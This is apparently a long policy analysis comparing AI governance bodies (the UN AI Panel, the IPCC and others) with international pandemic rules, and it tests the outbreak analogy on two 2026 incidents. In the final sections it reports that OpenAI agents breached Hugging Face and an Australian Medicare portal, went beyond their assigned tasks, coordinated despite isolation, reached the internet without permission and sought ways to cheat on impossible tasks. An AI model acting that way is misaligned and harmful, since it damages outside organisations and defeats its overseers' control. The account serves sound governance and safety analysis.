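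The surviving drafts show a little of the bargaining. In an early draft from June 2025, UN General Assembly negotiators described a panel that would issue "scientific assessments". By revision 3, dated 24 June, they had called the assessments "evidence-based" and added "balanced geographic representation" for the panel. They never agreed on detailed working rules. Oweke calls the final resolution vague and says governments accepted it out of expediency.

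### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, and Guterres proposed 40 members on 4 February 2026. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington says the members come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations. The list included two Americans and one Russian, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

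The United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier, but it now asked for a recorded vote on the list. The UN's summary of the meeting records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes could influence, and that the selection had not been transparent.

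The first complaint is a weak objection to this panel, because states cede no authority over AI to a body that is not allowed even to recommend policy. It makes more sense as a worry about what could come next, since many supporters hope that a shared assessment will lead to shared rules. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss, because the Secretary-General chose the final list from a very large pool and the Assembly voted on it as a whole.

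Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who Ukraine said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping poorer countries build their own capacity.

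US opposition matters mainly because the country has most of the world's leading AI companies and top-tier computing power. It had left the IPCC a month earlier. So the government best placed to act on the panel's findings has publicly rejected the panel, although American officials and companies can still read what it publishes.

### A preliminary report and a brief

The members first met in March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, using figures up to May, and released it on 1 July. It covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

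Several of the findings concern who controls AI. Ressa told reporters that companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and that American institutions produced 59 such models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel counted more than 40 governance instruments but found them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level. Some developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves and no outsider checks them. The panel concluded that the evidence did not yet allow confident statements about jobs and economic growth.

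Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre. Members did not have to endorse every point, so the report is somewhat less of a joint statement than she implied, but she was describing the same pull towards caution that critics have found in IPCC reports. Bengio dealt with it partly by talking about scenarios. He said that progress might stop next month, or AI might speed up AI research and improve much faster, and that governments need policies that would work in either case.

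Reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations, including on whether an international body should examine models before their release, and the co-chairs declined each time. A journalist from AFP objected that the IPCC had also spent years describing a problem without much effect. Bengio answered that scientists should keep facts apart from preferences, because mixing them distorts the facts. He said that people who had seen the arguments over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to separate its work from policy. This is a sound reason for keeping diplomats out of the drafting, but it doesn't answer the journalist's question about what would make anybody act on the facts.

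The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The brief covers the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. This one also went some way towards policy by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security". At the UN, collective security means that states treat a threat to one of them as a threat to all and respond together. No experiment can establish that AI belongs in that category, and governments would very probably have disputed the phrase if they had had to approve the text.

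Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties would give a government that disliked the brief's findings an easy reason to ignore them. They would not show that anything in the brief was wrong, and the brief was not flattering to OpenAI.

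The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has promised its first comprehensive report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. At the end of 2026, governments have only a preliminary report and a short unedited brief from it, which is too little to show whether the panel changes what they do.

### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly used the same resolution to create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's work. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can also take part. The agenda includes safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries.

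Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its report, and Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, reports that participants emphasised cooperation based on science. The formal product of each session is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

When reporters pressed her for recommendations, Ressa told them that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". But the resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and gives it no power to adopt rules. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priority areas, which will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Climate negotiators can put an IPCC finding into a treaty text or use it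 to judge national pledges, but so far there is no comparable negotiation on AI in which the panel's findings could be used.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | How often | What it covers | Company data | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its elected leaders, from nominations by governments and observers | Governments, line by line for the summary | Every 5 to 7 years | Climate science, impacts and responses | Seldom needed | Mainly governments, voluntarily |
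| GPAI | Governments nominated many of them | Its experts | No regular assessment | Projects on responsible AI, work and other subjects | No special access | Largely Canada and France |
| IPAIS (proposed) | Left open | Scientists | Regularly | AI safety and security | Voluntary reports by companies | Left open |
| Commission on Frontier AI (proposed) | Probably member states | Left open, possibly governments | Left open | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Left open | Left open |
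| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The chair and expert writers | About once a year | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Published sources | Britain supplies the secretariat |
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report (proposed) | Left to UN members | Governments and scientists together | Every few years | Risks and benefits of AI in general | Through the yearly report | UN |
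| Pouget and colleagues: yearly report (proposed) | A host organisation | Independent scientists | At least once a year | Risks of advanced AI | Trusted intermediaries | A host organisation |
| NeurIPS (proposed) | Open to researchers | Researchers | Tied to the yearly conference | Technical questions that matter for policy | No special access | The conference, which relies on industry money |
| UN AI Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Its members | Once a year, plus briefs | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | What developers choose to share | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |

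The division of work that Pouget and colleagues recommended has not come about. Independent experts write both the UN AI Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report every year. The reports differ in breadth, but governments don't negotiate the text of either, and nobody is producing the slower report that governments would write together with scientists. Bengio has led both existing reports. He is an obvious choice for either job, but agreement between the reports counts for less than it would if each had a different leader.

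### What the UN gave up by leaving the IPCC's model

The UN AI Panel departs from the IPCC in four main ways, and the case for each is different.

Publishing without government approval saves time and denies governments a veto. The UN AI Panel's figures on national shares of computing power compare countries much as the emissions material cut from the IPCC's 2014 summary did, and no delegation could delete them. But no government has accepted them either, so an official who receives the finished report can ignore it. For now I think the UN made the better choice, because the United States opposed the panel's existence and a rule of unanimous approval would probably have produced a very thin text or none.

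Judging by the figures on task length, the field changes fast enough to need a yearly report, but working at that speed makes the panel's coverage shallower. Forty people cover seven areas, fewer than six for each, alongside their ordinary jobs. The International AI Safety Report had more than 100 contributors for a narrower subject. The panel can consult outside experts informally, but its secretariat is small and has no budget of its own, which limits how much review it can organise. In six weeks, the panel can identify the main findings in each area but can't check them as thoroughly as IPCC authors check theirs.

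The IPCC has a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets its rules, approves its plans and elects its leaders. The UN AI Panel has no plenary, which protects it from the kind of deadlock that has held up the IPCC's seventh assessment, because the General Assembly already requires a yearly report and no group of states can keep postponing the date. But a plenary also decides what counts as a conflict of interest and how to settle disputes among authors, and it can change the rules when they fail, as when the IPCC tightened its procedures after the error about Himalayan glaciers. The UN AI Panel's members have to make such rules themselves, which is why Britain asked them to publish their procedures.

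Because the panel has no plenary, governments have no regular way to correct one part of its work. Their strongest tool is deciding whether the panel continues, which the General Assembly may do when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly could be judging the panel on a single comprehensive report, and governments unhappy with one part of the panel's work might be tempted to end the panel or rewrite its mandate.

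The remaining difference from the IPCC is the presence of company employees, and it is partly a matter of degree. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Oil-company employees have also written for the IPCC, but they were a few among hundreds of authors and worked on evidence that anyone could check. However, an AI panel without any company employees would know less about how developers train and test their models. Oweke doubts that governments can protect the panel from company influence while these members serve, and notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

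The resolution addresses conflicts of interest by requiring candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their declarations up to date. But it doesn't require the panel to publish the declarations, and it has no rule for what happens when a member has a conflict. The panel could fix both gaps without asking any government, by publishing the declarations and having members stand aside from passages about their own employers.

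Using company experts also does little to solve the shortage of data. An executive who serves in a personal capacity can explain how companies usually test their models, but normally has no right to share her employer's unpublished results. The intermediaries that Pouget and colleagues proposed would address this more directly because they could receive confidential results from every major developer and pass on combined figures. Companies would still have to agree to take part, or governments would have to require it.

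## How pandemic rules work and how they did in COVID-19

Scientific panels take months at best to report, but an outbreak can cross a border in a day, so the pandemic rules depend on governments reporting what they find within hours. For pandemics, premise 2 is that governments act sooner or better because they have the International Health Regulations (IHR) and the WHO. COVID-19 supports this only in part. The WHO learned of the outbreak within about a day of the first official notice in Wuhan, but it took another month to declare an international emergency, and too many governments then waited to see what would happen.

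### From a clinic to an international alarm

Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. The old version required reports of only three diseases (cholera, plague and yellow fever), so a government had no duty to report an outbreak of a new disease. The present version covers any event that might spread disease across borders. The full text is in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

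The procedure starts with local surveillance. Each state must have health workers who can notice more illness or death than normal and report it to higher authorities at once. National officials then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. States had five years to build this capacity and could ask for extensions, but by the extended deadline of 2014 only about a third had told the WHO they had done so.

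National officials assess the event by asking four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. The questions don't apply to smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza. A state must report even one case of these.

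This is a low bar, since officials don't need to know what the disease is or whether it spreads between people. An illness with no known cause that puts several people in intensive care meets it, because it is both serious and unusual. The fourth question is strange because it makes a government's fear that others will close their borders a reason to tell them.

A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. The deadline therefore doesn't stop local officials from keeping bad news from the national government, or a ministry from delaying its assessment.

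To get round this, the WHO may also use unofficial reports, such as news stories, posts by doctors and messages from other governments. Before acting on them, it has to ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. The WHO can offer to send experts but can't send them uninvited. If the state refuses and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments. It generally doesn't circulate a state's own notification until it has declared an emergency, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or some other condition makes wider disclosure necessary. This protects governments that report early but delays the information reaching their neighbours.

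The Director-General decides whether to declare an international health emergency, which the regulations define as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He consults the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The state can nominate an expert for the committee and present its case to the members, but it can't postpone the meeting or veto the decision.

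After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers. These are "non-binding advice" and lapse after three months unless he renews them. A government can go further than the WHO recommends. If it turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than a day, it must give the WHO its reasons, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider. A state that breaks the rules faces no fines or sanctions, and it has to go to arbitration only if it has agreed to.

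The regulations are essentially a bargain. A state that reports an outbreak takes an economic risk for everyone else's benefit, and in return other states are supposed to restrict travel and trade no more than they need to. The WHO can't force states to do either. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 within days of finding it, and many governments banned flights from southern Africa almost at once, which showed health ministries elsewhere that prompt reporting can do economic harm to the country that reports.

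### From Wuhan to the declaration

In May 2020 the WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. The reviewers, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, published a narrative of the first months, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), alongside their main report. The main dates are these:

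| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authorities send hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 31 December | They announce 27 cases, 7 of them severe. The WHO picks up the announcement and online reports of it |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China replies with details of 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts governments and publishes a notice |
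| 11 January | A Chinese laboratory publishes the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads from person to person |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee splits, and the Director-General does not declare an emergency. China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and the Director-General declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 other countries |
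| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with over 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

On 31 December the outbreak already met the test for notification, because a quarter of the known patients were severely ill and nobody knew the cause. That was enough regardless of how contagious the disease was. The WHO heard about the outbreak through unofficial channels that day, so the lack of a formal notification caused little delay. China took about two days to reply to the WHO instead of one, which also made little difference.

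The details that came late mattered much more. According to an Associated Press investigation in June 2020, Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before anyone published it. Other countries needed the genome to make a specific test. The WHO also relied largely on Chinese officials in the first three weeks of January for evidence on whether the virus spread between people. In the middle of the month, it told the public that those officials had found no clear evidence of such spread. The WHO had no right to send its own investigators to check.

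By 22 January the evidence was much better, and the delay that followed was the WHO's. Several members of the Emergency Committee thought it too early to declare an emergency and were unhappy that the rules allowed only a yes or a no. The panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting. In the eight days before the declaration, confirmed cases in China rose from 557 to 7,711, although wider testing accounts for part of the rise.

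### What the reviews blamed

In its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), the panel credits doctors in Wuhan with spotting the outbreak quickly. It found the formal procedures for notification and declaration "much too slow" for a fast-moving respiratory virus. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *COVID-19*, a short digest of the findings, describes an alert system that was "too slow — and too meek" and a WHO without enough power. The panel also thought the rules were too conservative because they made officials wait for confirmation when the early signs justified precaution. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration would have advised similar precaution.

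The panel was at least as critical of governments. It said too many of them took a "wait and see" approach after 30 January, when aggressive containment could still have prevented a pandemic. It called February 2020 "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. The panel also said that leaders who denied the science had eroded public trust, according to Medical Xpress (2021), which put the death toll at more than 3.3 million when the report came out in May 2021.

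These two criticisms point to different remedies. If the alarm was the problem, governments should give the WHO more power and a quicker procedure. But a faster alarm would have helped little if the problem was that governments ignored it. The dates favour this second view. The declaration came 30 days after the WHO first heard of the outbreak, and another 41 days passed before the WHO called it a pandemic. Governments wasted most of February, so they probably would not have made good use of eight more days in January.

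Some governments acted early. Taiwan, which isn't a member of the WHO, had been through SARS and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, based on little more than information already circulating online. So governments that were willing to act didn't need the WHO's emergency declaration, and it didn't persuade the rest.

The best defence of the alarm is that the WHO weakened it by advising against restrictions on travel and trade when the Director-General declared the emergency. Governments could easily conclude that they could carry on nearly as usual. Dozens of countries imposed restrictions anyway, and the WHO could do nothing about it. In *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak*, Roojin Habibi and other specialists in health law argued in February 2020 that many of these measures broke the regulations, because governments had gone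 beyond the WHO's advice without good evidence. Others have since defended early border closures as a way to buy time, at least for islands and other places that could actually close their borders.

The evidence for premise 2 is better on early warning than on response. The first known SARS patients fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but the government didn't report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. In 2019 the WHO learned of COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases. The internet and better laboratories probably account for some of the improvement, but the 2005 rules also gave the WHO the right to use what it found online and to demand an answer from governments, and it did both on 1 January 2020. The WHO has been less consistent in declaring emergencies. It took more than four months to declare one over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, compared with 30 days for COVID-19.

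Unequal access to vaccines was a separate failure, and the rules of the time barely dealt with it. Rich countries signed contracts with manufacturers before the vaccines existed and bought far more than they needed. The panel asked them to donate a billion doses. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, and that nearly 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. These estimates depend on models of how the virus would have spread, but nobody seriously disputes that poorer countries waited longer for vaccines.

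### The 2024 amendments

In June 2024 the WHO's members amended the regulations. The change that attracted most attention is a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". An international health emergency qualifies if a communicable disease causes it and four conditions hold, or are at high risk of holding in the case of the first three:

- the disease has spread widely to and within several countries;
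- it is too much for their health systems;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption;
- it needs rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action across all parts of government and society.

PAHO (2024), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, says the new "pandemic emergency" category in the International Health Regulations is meant to trigger more effective collaboration. Think Global Health (2024) traces the idea to early 2020, when the regulations did not define a pandemic. When the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, the word had no legal effect, but many governments took it more seriously than the formal emergency declaration six weeks earlier.

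The new level gives governments a stronger signal, but it wouldn't have sped up the response in January 2020. The Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency only if he has found that there is an international health emergency, and that finding was what was delayed. The higher level also adds little within the regulations, since most of the duties in a pandemic emergency also apply in an ordinary one. It will matter more if the Pandemic Agreement, described below, comes into force.

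Some less prominent amendments respond more directly to what happened in Wuhan. States must now apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. If a state refuses help and the risk is great, the WHO "should" tell other governments what it knows, where the previous wording was "may". The Director-General must also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines and medicines. Poorer countries wanted a new fund to pay for surveillance and other duties, but Think Global Health reports that the United States and some other rich countries resisted. The poorer countries settled for a mechanism to seek money and coordinate existing sources of funding.

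When states amended the International Health Regulations (IHR), they created a committee to help with implementation, which must be "non-punitive". They did not give the WHO a right to inspect or punish. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025 without ratification, because IHR amendments bind every party that doesn't reject them in time.

An Ebola outbreak has since tested the revised rules. On 17 May 2026 the Director-General declared an international health emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, after consulting both governments. *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DR Congo, Uganda a global health emergency* (Belge, 2026) reported about 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak. The WHO did not classify it as a pandemic emergency. Six months later, the WHO (2026) reported more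 than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces.

The early figures were probably too low, as the WHO warned at the time, so the outbreak may have grown less steeply than the reported numbers did. The strain has no approved vaccine or specific treatment, and health workers in the region have few resources. More people might have died without the declaration. But raising an alarm doesn't by itself stop an outbreak, which also takes money, staff and medicines that the regulations don't supply.

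### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

States negotiated the Pandemic Agreement to deal with some of what the regulations leave out. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted it on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

At the end of 2026, the WHO Pandemic Agreement has no ratifications because it isn't open for signature. States adopted the main text but put off the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

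The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange in which governments quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers that use the system share what they make from them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% and sell the WHO the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. These figures come from *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The article also acknowledges that the agreement gives the WHO no power to impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

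States have good reason to want vaccines in return for sharing virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu with the WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 governments agreed on a system for influenza under which manufacturers promise the WHO part of their pandemic vaccine production. The annex would extend this idea to other diseases. It would in effect reward countries for sharing, whereas the IHR rely on a duty that nobody enforces.

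The dispute is about whether countries that share pathogen data can be certain of a reward. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want researchers to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries fear that they would hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines, since nobody can hold a company to a promise without knowing that it used the data. This is a strong point, but there is also a good argument for open access. Scientists began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of 11 January 2020 because anyone could download the sequence, and a registration system with contracts would have to avoid slowing that work down.

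Other basic questions remain open. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy group for developing countries, describes talks in September about which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee them. Some delegations saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has told negotiators that their real deadline is the next pandemic.

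Governments have already missed the official deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both pathogen access and benefit-sharing, with three more rounds due between January and March 2027. According to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027. Even if they succeed, ratification will take longer, so the main treaty inspired by the outbreak in Wuhan would still not be in force more than seven years after it began.

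### The United States leaves

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19 among his reasons. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments.

The most immediate effect was financial. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and in May 2025 the remaining members approved a 2026–27 budget about a fifth smaller than the WHO had first planned. The Independent Panel had found the WHO too weak even before these cuts.

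The effect on reporting is less clear. A country can be a party to the regulations without belonging to the WHO, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are, but the regulations have no provision for a member that leaves. American officials can still tell the WHO about an outbreak, and they have an interest in hearing about outbreaks elsewhere. But they no longer vote on the rules, and other governments have less reason to expect American help if they report an outbreak.

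The departure also makes the annex harder to complete. Many leading vaccine makers are American, and the trade is worth much less to poorer countries if those companies stay out. An American company could still sign a contract with the WHO, because the contracts would bind manufacturers directly. But the US government would have no duty under the agreement to encourage it to sign, or to let doses leave the country in a pandemic.

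## Does an AI incident behave like an outbreak?

In the pandemic analogy, premise 1 is that AI incidents resemble outbreaks in the ways that make early warning useful, and premise 3 is that no difference between them cancels the benefit. Until recently, people could only argue about these premises using imagined cases. Two incidents in mid-2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, left a good enough record of who knew what, and when, to test both premises.

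### Two incidents and their dates

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. Hugging Face published a notice about the intrusion on 16 July. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

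In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July and, in an update eight days later, mentioned work on the effects on other third parties.

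The other incident came first but took much longer to become public. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an address the responsible agency keeps for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

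| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Affected organisation notices | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connects the event to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

### Crossing borders and spreading

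Both incidents support the claim that AI failures cross borders. The Medicare agent worked for an American company and entered an Australian government website. Hugging Face is also based in the United States, but developers worldwide download models from it, so an attacker who altered them could have harmed users in many countries. Hugging Face found no sign that this had happened.

However, an outbreak can also keep spreading after it crosses a border. An infected traveller who lands in Sydney can start an epidemic in Australia. The agent that reached the Medicare portal read some files and wrote a small test file, and investigators have not described any onward spread.

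The Hugging Face attack looks more like contagion. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at the company. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. About 700 later took part in the attack, and some recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the activity also extended to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

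An agent could therefore pick up a harmful plan through contact with others, as a person picks up a virus. But OpenAI started every one of these agents, so their number did not grow through contact as infections do. More joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity dropped after many of the runs ended on 12 July. A model that copied itself onto outside computers and kept running there would be much more like a virus.

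Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks that pass from person to person from those with a common source, such as a contaminated well. Many AI incidents are likely to have a common source because thousands of copies of one model share its faults. Many of the agents in July had also mistakenly received impossible tasks, which gave them the same reason to look for a way to cheat. Ordinary software already fails like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide within hours, although none of them infected another. Health officials can stop an outbreak from a contaminated well by closing it, so the best model for this kind of AI incident may be a product recall rather than an international alert.

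### Growth and early warning

Outbreaks can spread faster than the institutions monitoring them can track, as COVID-19 did in January 2020. In the July attack, which moved even faster, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face notified the public more than three days later, which is quick for a corporate disclosure.

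People also compare the growth of AI capabilities to an epidemic, since both can look unimportant until a few more doublings make them overwhelming. The comparison is a fair reason to act before the damage is large, but a weak basis for a forecast. Researchers can estimate when an epidemic will slow because it is running short of people to infect, but they have no comparable way to estimate when progress in AI will slow.

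Early warning helps in both cases because other people can act on it. A health ministry can prepare tests and hospital beds, and a company can change passwords, repair the software that an agent exploited and search its records for the same traces. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw that its agents had exploited in a product other companies also use. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, it reviewed older runs and found the Australian breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Hospitals similarly re-examine cases of unexplained pneumonia when they learn of a new disease. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

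A warning helps only if somebody recognises it. Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm when they saw something they couldn't explain, whereas OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs of its incident could have prompted an earlier response. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal system and shut that system down. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the sequence of events that ended at Hugging Face began on 8 July.

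### Escape from the laboratory

Some epidemics have started in research. The influenza strain that returned in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

The July attack also began in research. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, much as virologists need live virus for some experiments. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards.

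Laboratory safety is a small part of pandemic prevention because most epidemics begin in nature. Every advanced AI system begins on a developer's computers, so rules for testing there would cover the start of a much larger share of incidents.

Laboratories that handle pathogens follow safety rules set at four biosafety levels. At level 1, scientists can handle harmless organisms on an open bench. Level 2 is for disease-causing germs, such as salmonella, that ordinary precautions can usually control. At level 3, where scientists study tuberculosis, air flows inward so that germs don't drift out. Level 4 is for Ebola and similar viruses, and staff often wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

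The AI company Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet much use to an attacker. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. In May 2025 it applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did.

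Both schemes share the useful idea that precautions should rise with the danger and be in place before the work starts. They differ in who decides the level and on what evidence. Scientists have studied most of the dangerous pathogens for decades, and in many countries a public authority licenses and inspects the laboratories that hold them. Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models against them, and had to rely on tests that a model might recognise as tests.

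Biosafety levels are also rules for keeping organisms in, whereas an AI company usually wants to sell access to its model. Anthropic therefore set separate requirements for storing a model and for deploying it. In 2023 the storage requirements were mostly about keeping thieves out, but the July attack went from the inside out, during tests. The comparison with a pathogen laboratory fits best at the testing stage, because the system is most dangerous with its safeguards off, and nobody outside needs access to it yet.

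### What makes an AI alarm easier to run

A new disease can appear in any village or market, so the International Health Regulations (IHR) depend on surveillance almost everywhere. Only a few companies make the most capable AI systems, and governments know who they are and where to find them. These companies also keep detailed records. OpenAI could establish within weeks what individual agents had done in June, whereas researchers still don't know who caught COVID-19 first.

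This is probably the greatest advantage an AI alarm would have, but it depends on the cooperation of the companies, which have the most to lose from disclosure. This dependence can affect even outside investigators. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact any non-public information, though METR says it lost almost nothing important to its conclusions. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this influenced its editorial judgements. Governments that report outbreaks similarly fear travel bans.

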